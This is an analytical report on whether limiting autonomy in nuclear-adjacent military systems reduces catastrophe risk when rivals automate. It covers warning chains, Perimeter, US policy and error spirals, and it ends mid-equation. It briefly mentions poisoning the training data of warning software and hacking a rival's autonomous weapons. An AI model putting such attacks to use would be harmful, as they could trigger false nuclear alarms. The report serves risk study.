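# Whether limiting autonomy in military systems close to nuclear weapons lowers the risk of catastrophe when rivals automate

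## Nuclear-adjacent systems and what it means to bound their autonomy

A nuclear-adjacent system is a military system that does not itself launch nuclear weapons but can inform, trigger or threaten their use. Examples include early-warning satellites, missile defences, drones that hunt submarines, and software that assembles intelligence for commanders. Armed forces are handing more of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI is all but certain to spread into nuclear-adjacent systems, though he found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build it into nuclear command itself.

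Bounded autonomy means letting a system act on its own only within set limits of task, target, place, time or authority, and requiring a human decision beyond them. It is disputed whether a state that bounds its own nuclear-adjacent systems lowers the risk of catastrophe even if its rivals do not. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI as a global risk, set the threshold for catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years.

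The question is hard because a state can limit only its own machines. A government can order its drones to stay away from foreign missile submarines, but it doesn't control the software a rival uses to interpret radar data, and a false alarm in either country can start a war. Its limits may also change the rival's choices. The rival may feel less need to keep its missiles ready for instant launch, or it may see a chance to gain an advantage.

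### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. Arrangements differ between countries, and most governments keep theirs secret. Those of the United States are the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must ensure that an authorised order gets through and prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

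*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the path from first warning to launch. The path begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to NORAD (the US-Canadian aerospace warning command), US Strategic Command in Omaha and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

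Next, in the assessment stage, officers have to distinguish a real launch from background such as aurora or solar glare, then decide whether the missile threatens anything they are charged with defending. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can confirm an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Officers wait for this confirmation because radar and infrared rely on different physics, so a glitch in one should not appear in the other.

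If confidence is high enough, an emergency conference forms by telephone. Increasingly senior people join, usually ending with the president, although in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president alone makes the decision and needs nobody's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and perhaps half that from submarines close to the coast. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president under ten minutes to absorb the information and choose.

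The Pentagon centre checks the president's identity code and can send an encrypted order of about 150 characters within a minute. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews, and only two need to turn their keys to fire the missiles.

People are involved in every stage of this path after detection, but nearly everything they know about the attack comes from sensors and software, and they have little time to question it.

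### Warning errors and the pressure to launch

Warning systems can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Making a system more sensitive reduces false negatives but produces more false positives, and no setting eliminates both. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual that describes the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable but never zero. The manual also shows that the US military chooses different settings for different purposes. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the manual requires "unambiguous" warning, a standard that Hayes thinks no real sensor can meet.

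Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is a way around the trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite and radar each give a false indication in one of every 1,000 doubtful events. If the errors have unrelated causes, both will be wrong in one of every million such events. Software that merges the two feeds before anyone looks at them can undo this gain, because a single software fault would corrupt both.

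The danger of a false positive depends on a state's nuclear posture. Under launch on warning, a state is ready to fire its nuclear weapons on sensor evidence, before any warhead lands, so a false positive can lead directly to a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option respond that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

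A state can wait before responding to a warning if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If its submarines are safely at sea, a missed warning would be terrible but would not disarm it. A state that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to fear missing a real attack, and so to act early. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, expect that fear of falling behind in AI may push some states towards launch on warning for this reason. An automated system that isn't connected to a warning network can therefore still make a false alarm more dangerous, by making the other side's deterrent look vulnerable.

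### The systems around the path

Early warning is part of NC3, but it also serves conventional war. The satellites that watch for a strategic attack also feed regional missile warning, and Hayes notes that a fault in a shared satellite or ground station could affect both. At the time of the 2011 manual, US ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received satellite data directly and could pass it into tactical radio networks. This allows a base to be defended sooner, but it also creates more places where a bad report can enter.

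Missile defence overlaps with warning in a similar way. The upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain both warn of attack and supply tracking data for interceptors, so changing them for one purpose may disrupt the other. Defences also directly affect second-strike capability, since retaliation works only if the surviving missiles get through.

Intelligence fusion is the merging of many feeds into one picture. It is usually done in a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. Shanahan's examples include computer vision in the Pentagon's Project Maven and language models that staff use for mission analysis. He worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not know that AI shaped the assessment in front of them. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes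 further and proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

Submarine tracking threatens the forces that allow a state to wait before launching its nuclear weapons. Swarms of underwater drones stationed in narrow passages might follow missile submarines as they leave port. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), judged the necessary sensors still immature. They thought truck-mounted missile launchers would become vulnerable sooner, to reconnaissance drones combined with automated analysis of radar, satellite and electronic data.

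A cyber attacker might poison the data used to train a rival's warning software, so that it misses a real attack or reports a false one. Klare and Liang add that the attacker may trust such sabotage too much and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Su and colleagues note that non-nuclear AI-enabled weapons, some aimed at NC3, give even states without nuclear arms a way to disrupt a nuclear power's forces.

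Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Radar tracking does not reveal which one is on board, so a defender may have to guess. These missiles are part of a wider problem, the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, which the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) ranks as arguably more worrying than AI inside NC3. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation of communications satellites also serves both nuclear and conventional forces, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). An enemy that struck it to win a conventional battle would also cut a nuclear command link.

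A list of nuclear-adjacent systems could be almost endless, because so many sensors and networks feed, or could feed, nuclear decisions. A system can usefully be counted as nuclear-adjacent if its error or its success could change what a leader believes about an incoming nuclear attack or about the survival of the country's own deterrent. This test normally excludes logistics software for a tank brigade. It includes a drone that follows missile submarines, because even a drone that works perfectly could make the submarines' owner doubt that they would survive an attack.

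### Five kinds of limit

The closest thing to an agreed list of limits comes from diplomacy over battlefield weapons. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), from a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, proposes limiting what types of target a weapon may engage on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times. The text is still a draft. In November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts are mainly concerned with the laws of war. The useful limits for nuclear-adjacent systems, many of which carry no weapon, are somewhat broader.

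A task limit defines what a system may do. Klare and Liang recommend keeping strategic early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to transfer the output of one to the other. The warning software may then only issue warnings. Such limits are harder to impose on AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal across several systems with little supervision. Shanahan expects that directing agents to a task will be far easier than enforcing prohibitions on what they do.

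Limits on target and area restrict what a system may act against and where. A navy might allow an underwater drone to follow attack submarines but not ballistic missile submarines, and bar it from the waters where a rival keeps its missile submarines. The area limit is easier to trust because it requires only reliable navigation, while the target limit works only if the drone's sensors can distinguish the two types of submarine.

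Autonomy can also be limited in time. Maas and colleagues recount that dozens of countries have for years defended their ships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A captain could switch such a gun to automatic only for the minutes of an attack. Klare and Liang want any autonomous weapon to shut down automatically if it loses radio contact with its controllers. This rule suits aircraft better than submarines, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and the rule would prevent most long underwater patrols.

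A limit on authority determines whose approval an action needs. The manual that Hayes examined requires operators at regional warning stations to take two separate actions, such as entering the release command twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The commander can therefore remove this safeguard against hasty reports when haste is most likely, so any description of such a limit has to include who may lift it.

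Last, a state can reserve irreversible steps for a person, whatever else it delegates. Nobody can recall or disarm a land-based or submarine-launched missile after launch, whereas a bomber can turn round. The rule might let planning software reposition sensors or draft a strike, but require an officer to approve an attack on a satellite or a warning radar. Alerts are a borderline case because a commander can stand forces down again, but a rival may already have seen them move and reacted.

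### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Public debate mostly describes autonomy by the operator's role. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can supervise the system and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is running. American weapons policy uses related categories, based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A weapon that selects and engages targets without further input counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, according to the policy wording reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

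Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US weapons policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. American promises to keep a human in the loop concern nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found that states share no definition of "in the loop", "on the loop" or "human control".

Even with perfect definitions, all three phrases would describe only the human's authority over a system, not the limits on its task, area or operating time. A planning tool that needs an officer's approval for every proposal has a human in the loop, yet it may search a rival's whole territory for targets, run without pause through a crisis, and list a communications bunker that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Klare and Liang describe a similar danger, in which badly coded or badly trained software gives too little weight to escalation and its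 plans lead to unintended strikes on nuclear command facilities. The officer's approval helps only if the officer notices the danger, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes that less likely. By contrast, an unarmed drone that patrols a friendly harbour for an hour without supervision has its human out of the loop, but it poses almost no nuclear danger because its task, area and time are tightly bounded.

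### Three routes to catastrophe

Limits on autonomy can raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on how a catastrophe would come about. Maas and colleagues distinguish technical failures and operator errors from changes that AI brings to the conditions in which leaders decide. Dividing the second category into accidental and intentional catastrophes gives three routes to catastrophe.

In a technical failure, a machine malfunctions or produces a false result, and the error leads to nuclear use. Klare and Liang imagine warning software that trains on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, learns patterns peculiar to the simulations, and then mistakes a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

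Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's action makes a conflict more severe without that side expecting or intending it. This can happen even when the machines work as intended. For example, one side might send reconnaissance drones deep into enemy territory to find conventional targets, and the other might see them near its mobile nuclear launchers and conclude that a disarming strike is coming. Error and misreading can also combine, as when a faulty drone crashes into a launcher and the launcher's owner takes the crash for an attack. It makes sense to class such a case by its first event, here a technical failure, because a limit on the drone could have stopped the sequence at that point.

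A government can also attack deliberately, without any mistake, if it decides that striking first is better than waiting, perhaps because its sensors have located the other side's missiles or because it fears losing its own. Shanahan regards AI that can reliably find submarines and mobile launchers as especially destabilising because it strengthens both motives.

When the yearly probabilities are small, the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from technical failure, inadvertent escalation and deliberate attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that technical failure on each side contributes a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, and that one state's limits halve its own share. The total falls by 1 in 10,000, even though the rival's machines are unchanged. If the same limits weaken the state enough to raise the chance of deliberate attack by more than that, and inadvertent escalation stays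 as likely as before, the total risk rises. But the chance of deliberate attack could also fall, because a rival that no longer fears for its submarines has less reason to strike first.

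## How far the nuclear powers are automating and what limits they have set

Most arguments about restraint rest on the assumption that rivals are automating with little restraint, and American policy now rests partly on it too. In his June 2026 order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, President Trump accuses unnamed competitors of using such technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

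How far the nuclear powers are automating depends on the system. Conventional forces are automating fast, and the United States is the best-documented case. Warning and command networks are also gaining software, but governments keep most of the details secret. There is no public evidence that any nuclear power lets a machine make the launch decision, though Russia and North Korea have arrangements that come closest.

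### The launch decision

The United States has made the broadest promise. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration pledged to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year. Chris McGuire, who also served in that administration, had suggested something similar in 2021. He remembers that defence officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would automate the decision.

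The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and assessment, which come before the president's decision, but it doesn't exclude AI from those stages. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to improve detection and early warning. He wants to reserve the decision to use the weapons for the president.

The pledge is legally weak. A posture review is policy, so a new administration can drop it. Congress endorsed a related principle in its defence act for 2025, but only as a statement of policy. The firmest rule, in a framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 AI memorandum, NSM-25, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear steps. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex,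 where the rule may survive. There is no public evidence that the Trump administration wants to automate a launch, but the published American rules against it are weaker than they were in 2024.

Russia reported to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China joined the United States in 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders dislike handing consequential decisions to anyone or anything, which is a reason to believe such assurances. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, may order a launch. India's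 2003 doctrine reserves that authority for civilian political leaders, and Pakistan gives it to a National Command Authority under the prime minister.

Even a leader who guards power jealously has good reason to hand over launch authority in advance if they expect to die in the first minutes of a war. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether machines or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike.

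### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear, and their engineers built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to deal with it. The system entered service in the mid-1980s. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike destroyed the Soviet leadership, and under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, as Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* recounts from an analysis by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. The usual fuller account comes largely from retired Soviet officers:

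1. In a crisis, the top leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. This gives provisional permission to retaliate. In ordinary times the system is dormant.
2. Sensors across the country look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shock, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it goes no further, since the leaders can presumably give their own orders.
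4. If the sensors indicate explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to fire, it launches command rockets that carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they fly over the country, the rockets broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

On this account, Perimeter is a form of predelegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders or machines in advance to act under stated conditions. People switch the system on, software checks whether the conditions are met, and people then fire the command rockets.

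Nobody outside Russia can confirm whether the crew, the second human step, has real discretion or has orders to fire whenever the conditions are met. Soviet designers also considered a version with no crew. By most accounts the leadership rejected it, but some describe the system as fully automatic. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter was still on duty. Its current sensors, software and activation rules are secret, so any claim that Russia has added modern AI to it is a guess.

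Perimeter could also either lower or raise nuclear risk. A leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful alarm, because retaliation no longer depends on that leader surviving. But the system could contribute to mistaken retaliation if it were activated, communications failed, and a nuclear explosion occurred for some reason other than the attack it is designed to answer. All three conditions are more likely in war than in peacetime. A few American analysts nevertheless want a similar system for the United States.

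A government could also use automated launch as a threat. In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe an experiment based on a hypothetical crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO comes to its defence. Over 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public took part. Some participants read that people controlled the threatened strike, and others read that an automated system would react once it detected NATO's intervention. With the automated version, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't change their position. Still, the effect is large enough to give a government some reason to falsely claim that it has an automated system,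 so such claims need as much checking as promises of human control.

### Warning and command networks

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon is now modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and Agahi expects that AI could change how operators process, verify and see warning data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points to more routine uses, such as planning and forecasting which parts need maintenance. Errors in warning data carry a much greater nuclear danger, because a bad summary of radar data could reach the president, whereas a bad maintenance forecast might ground a bomber.

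Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continued, such as on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

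According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are hurrying to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* also says all three are integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure "at speed", with no agreement on what human control would mean in practice.

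The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they fly, by sabotage, cyberattack or a pre-emptive strike. AI could help by predicting when a launch is coming. The magazine reports that Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for a strategic decision-making platform and has tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That leaves 7,000 errors, or about 19 a day. The relevant figure here is how often the product would wrongly predict a missile launch, which can't be worked out from a total that mixes predictions of every kind.

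This is good reason to worry about left-of-launch tools, but it doesn't refute Scharre and Depp. Software that predicts a North Korean launch is nuclear-adjacent and can frighten the other side and mislead a president, but it isn't part of the American launch chain. The two camps are also partly answering different questions, because a department can treat nuclear AI as a low priority and still keep adding it.

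Conventional and nuclear software may not stay separate, either. The Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, which warns that misconfigured conventional software could then cause accidental nuclear use. AI bought for conventional war could thus enter nuclear operations without anyone deciding to automate them.

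For decades China relied on a small nuclear force that would retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe a move to "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. President Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and the network can alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

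Schwartz and Horowitz write that China has about 600 warheads and is on course to have around 1,500 by 2035. Many of the new missiles are meant for fixed silos, which an enemy can locate in advance, so China has a growing reason to launch them early. These claims come mainly from American officials, who have an interest in stressing Chinese capabilities. China says it keeps a minimal force and would never use nuclear weapons first.

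None of this evidence shows how much AI is in the Chinese network. But a posture that leaves only minutes between detection and decision creates demand for software that can tell real attacks from false alarms, and a promise that a person will decide does not limit that software.

### American conventional forces

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News, in a report carried by NDTV, found that a new chapter on the future envisages a move from a human in the loop, who now initiates actions, to a human on the loop, who monitors actions that AI initiates. One passage in the doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

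The passage is a forecast and authorises nothing by itself. The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for the effects of their weapons, and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is consistent with the forecast because the official was describing the present. The doctrine's reasoning still matters because it treats a rival's automation as a reason to take humans out of American systems. Russian and Chinese planners can use the same argument.

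In May, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. NSPM-11, issued in June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up adoption, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and buy the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, so the order doesn't require anyone to approve each action.

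The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending when Tan wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) in late July, and by early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, since it kept the targeting doctrine off its website. The latest public version is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the contents of any new version are unknown.

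The 2023 directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires certain weapons to pass a senior review. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But Horowitz has pointed out that the text does not require a human in the loop.

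The directive's scope is the larger problem for nuclear-adjacent systems. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, as reproduced in AGORA, excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an unarmed drone that follows missile submarines, or software that merges warning data or drafts a strike plan.

Some members of Congress want to close part of this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which the analyst Bryan Clark called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's bill would write human-judgement rules for autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In a letter to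 the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of how the changes might raise the risk of friendly fire, and feared that adversaries could deliberately provoke accidents in hastily fielded systems.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the ten said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill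 the rest. With so few staff, the Pentagon would find it hard to enforce a limit on autonomy that depends on monitoring in the field.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for first operations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers.

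The command is still a plan, and Vincent writes that it needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create it under existing law, though the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The services are not waiting for the command, and the Army has ordered its staff to speed up autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance for fielding by fiscal year 2028. Those machines may or may not become nuclear-adjacent, depending on where commanders send them and what the machines are used to look for.

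### Conventional forces elsewhere

Chinese leaders have made "intelligentised" warfare an official goal, and the navy displayed very large uncrewed submarines at a parade in September 2025. Such craft could lay mines, watch a strait or follow other submarines, but their intended use was not clear from the parade. China's DF-26 missile is more clearly linked to nuclear weapons because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Chinese engineers have published widely on software that recognises ships in satellite images, which would help a DF-26 crew find an aircraft carrier. There is no public information on how much of this work the missile forces use. If they use it, an American attempt to disable the targeting network in a conventional war could look like an attack on China's nuclear forces.

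Russia has strong practical reasons to automate. Drones cause an estimated 70% of its casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is harder to jam. But humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used there, according to an NPR report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A person would presumably order its launch, but the drone would have to navigate by itself for much of the voyage because it would be largely out of radio contact under water.

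In Geneva in November 2026, Russia obstructed talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Banner and Backbone's summary lists Britain among the countries that also resisted binding rules, while news reports disagree about France's position.

A British policy of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, according to The Cove. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, commissioned by the British government, found that armed forces are digitising non-nuclear command quickly, and that the added connections give attackers more openings and can increase miscalculation in a crisis. Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea, which gives them less reason to speed up a launch decision than a state with vulnerable missiles has.

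India and Pakistan have less time to react, because missiles could cross between them in minutes. Both used drones heavily in their May 2025 conflict. Neither government publishes much about AI in its nuclear forces, and the most specific claim about its use in a crisis between them comes from Rhombus, a company that sells the software involved. The New Republic reports that, according to Rhombus officials, the software identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, and so helped calm a confrontation. If the claim is true, AI helped prevent a false alarm, and a rule barring such software from the assessment would have made the confrontation harder to calm.

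## The argument for restraint whatever rivals do

Unilateral restraint means limiting one's own forces even if rivals don't limit theirs. It still allows software like the product that Rhombus credits with helping to calm India and Pakistan, since a tool that helps an analyst recognise a harmless movement at a missile base may well prevent a mistake. Supporters of restraint want states to limit what such a tool may do before a person has looked at its output.

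Advocates of restraint argue that a state's own errors can start a nuclear war, that a rival's recklessness does not make those errors less dangerous, and that two automated sides are more dangerous than one.

Many analysts worry about error. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a search of articles on AI in nuclear operations. Apart from the US military's own views and comment on using AI in arms control, most comment was negative, largely because the writers feared accidental or inadvertent escalation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, call this position "nuclear automation pessimism". Far fewer authors say that a state should hold back alone.

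### How a state's own machines could start a war

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives the most detailed account of error. It argues that automated systems are often brittle, meaning that they work very well in the conditions their designers foresaw but can fail badly outside them. In 2007, a software fault disabled the navigation, fuel subsystems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

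A nuclear crisis would take an automated system far outside the conditions its designers could foresee. Nobody has data on what precedes a surprise attack by one nuclear power on another, because none has happened. A state preparing its missiles to strike first may look just like one preparing them because it fears an attack. Engineers can write rules to distinguish the two, or train a model on simulations, but they can't check either method against a real case. Horowitz and colleagues think years of good performance in peacetime could make matters worse, because leaders would come to trust the software even though its peacetime record is almost no evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. Machine learning has improved enormously since 2019, and some of their remarks on its immaturity are out of date, but there is still no data from a real surprise attack between nuclear powers.

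Because real attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the software is excellent. Suppose a program assesses a rival's intentions once a day, never misses real preparations for an attack, and wrongly reports them on one day in 10,000. It would then raise a false alarm about once every 27 years. If real preparations occur on one day in a million, there would still be about 100 false alarms for every true one.

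A program can also do harm without malfunctioning. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed one called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It compared Soviet and American strength to alert leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. As Horowitz and colleagues recount, intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched the leaders' existing beliefs about American intentions, and the program's output then reinforced the leaders' fears. People made all the important decisions, so reserving the launch order for a human would have changed nothing. Limiting the program's task might have helped, for instance by letting it track forces but not calculate when to strike.

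Shanahan is more concerned with errors that spread. A small mistake by a flawed model in an intelligence system far from the nuclear forces may grow into a large one as it passes through other models. In a hypothetical case where an assessment passes through ten models, each right 99% of the time and failing independently, about one assessment in ten will contain an error. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, so commanders can't find out beforehand how such errors would combine.

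He concludes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a grave harm is a reason to hold back. He expects the risks of making nuclear decisions much faster, or with less human involvement, to outweigh the benefits. He doesn't want to halt AI adoption. Among other things, he wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, which they could do without consulting anyone abroad.

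Precaution alone can't settle the matter, though, because a failure of deterrence would also be a catastrophe. The better reason for caution is that a limit is easier to reverse than a war. If a navy restricts drones it already owns, it can lift the restriction in an afternoon. Restraint in development is harder to reverse, because a state that never built the drones would need years to catch up.

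### When both sides automate

If a rival runs its warning network on untested software, the danger from that side rises. The first state's own software is still as likely to misread a radar return as it was before, so automating in response would add to the danger without making that state safer.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that some kinds of automation might help when only one side has them but do harm when both do. For example, a state that can act faster may deter attacks better and give its leaders more time to decide, but if both sides react at machine speed, the result could harm both. On this view, a rival's automation makes one's own restraint more valuable, the opposite of the reasoning in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine.

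Suppose two navies have drones patrolling the same strait. Each side has programmed its drones to move closer when the other's do, and to jam the other side's communications within a certain distance. A chance encounter triggers both sets of rules, and within minutes, with every machine working as designed, one side has jammed a satellite link that also carries nuclear orders. If just one navy required an officer's approval before jamming, the sequence could stop there.

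The same danger exists in cyberspace, where an autonomous program might accidentally enter an adversary's strategic network during a conventional war. Horowitz and colleagues also consider a third country that hacks one side's autonomous weapons to turn two of its enemies against each other. With fighting at machine speed, the victim would have very little time to work out who was responsible. Leaders who fear losing before they can follow the battle might use nuclear weapons early.

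Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, attribute much of the danger to the people who use these systems. They argue that existing AI could cause a nuclear war by worsening human blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming decision-makers with information. None of this requires a machine that has hostile aims or controls a missile. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association fears that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke retaliation. He says that India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but gives no evidence that an autonomous system chose the target.

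### The four-part sum

The argument can be written as a short sum. Let R be the yearly probability of a nuclear catastrophe:

R = a + b + c + d

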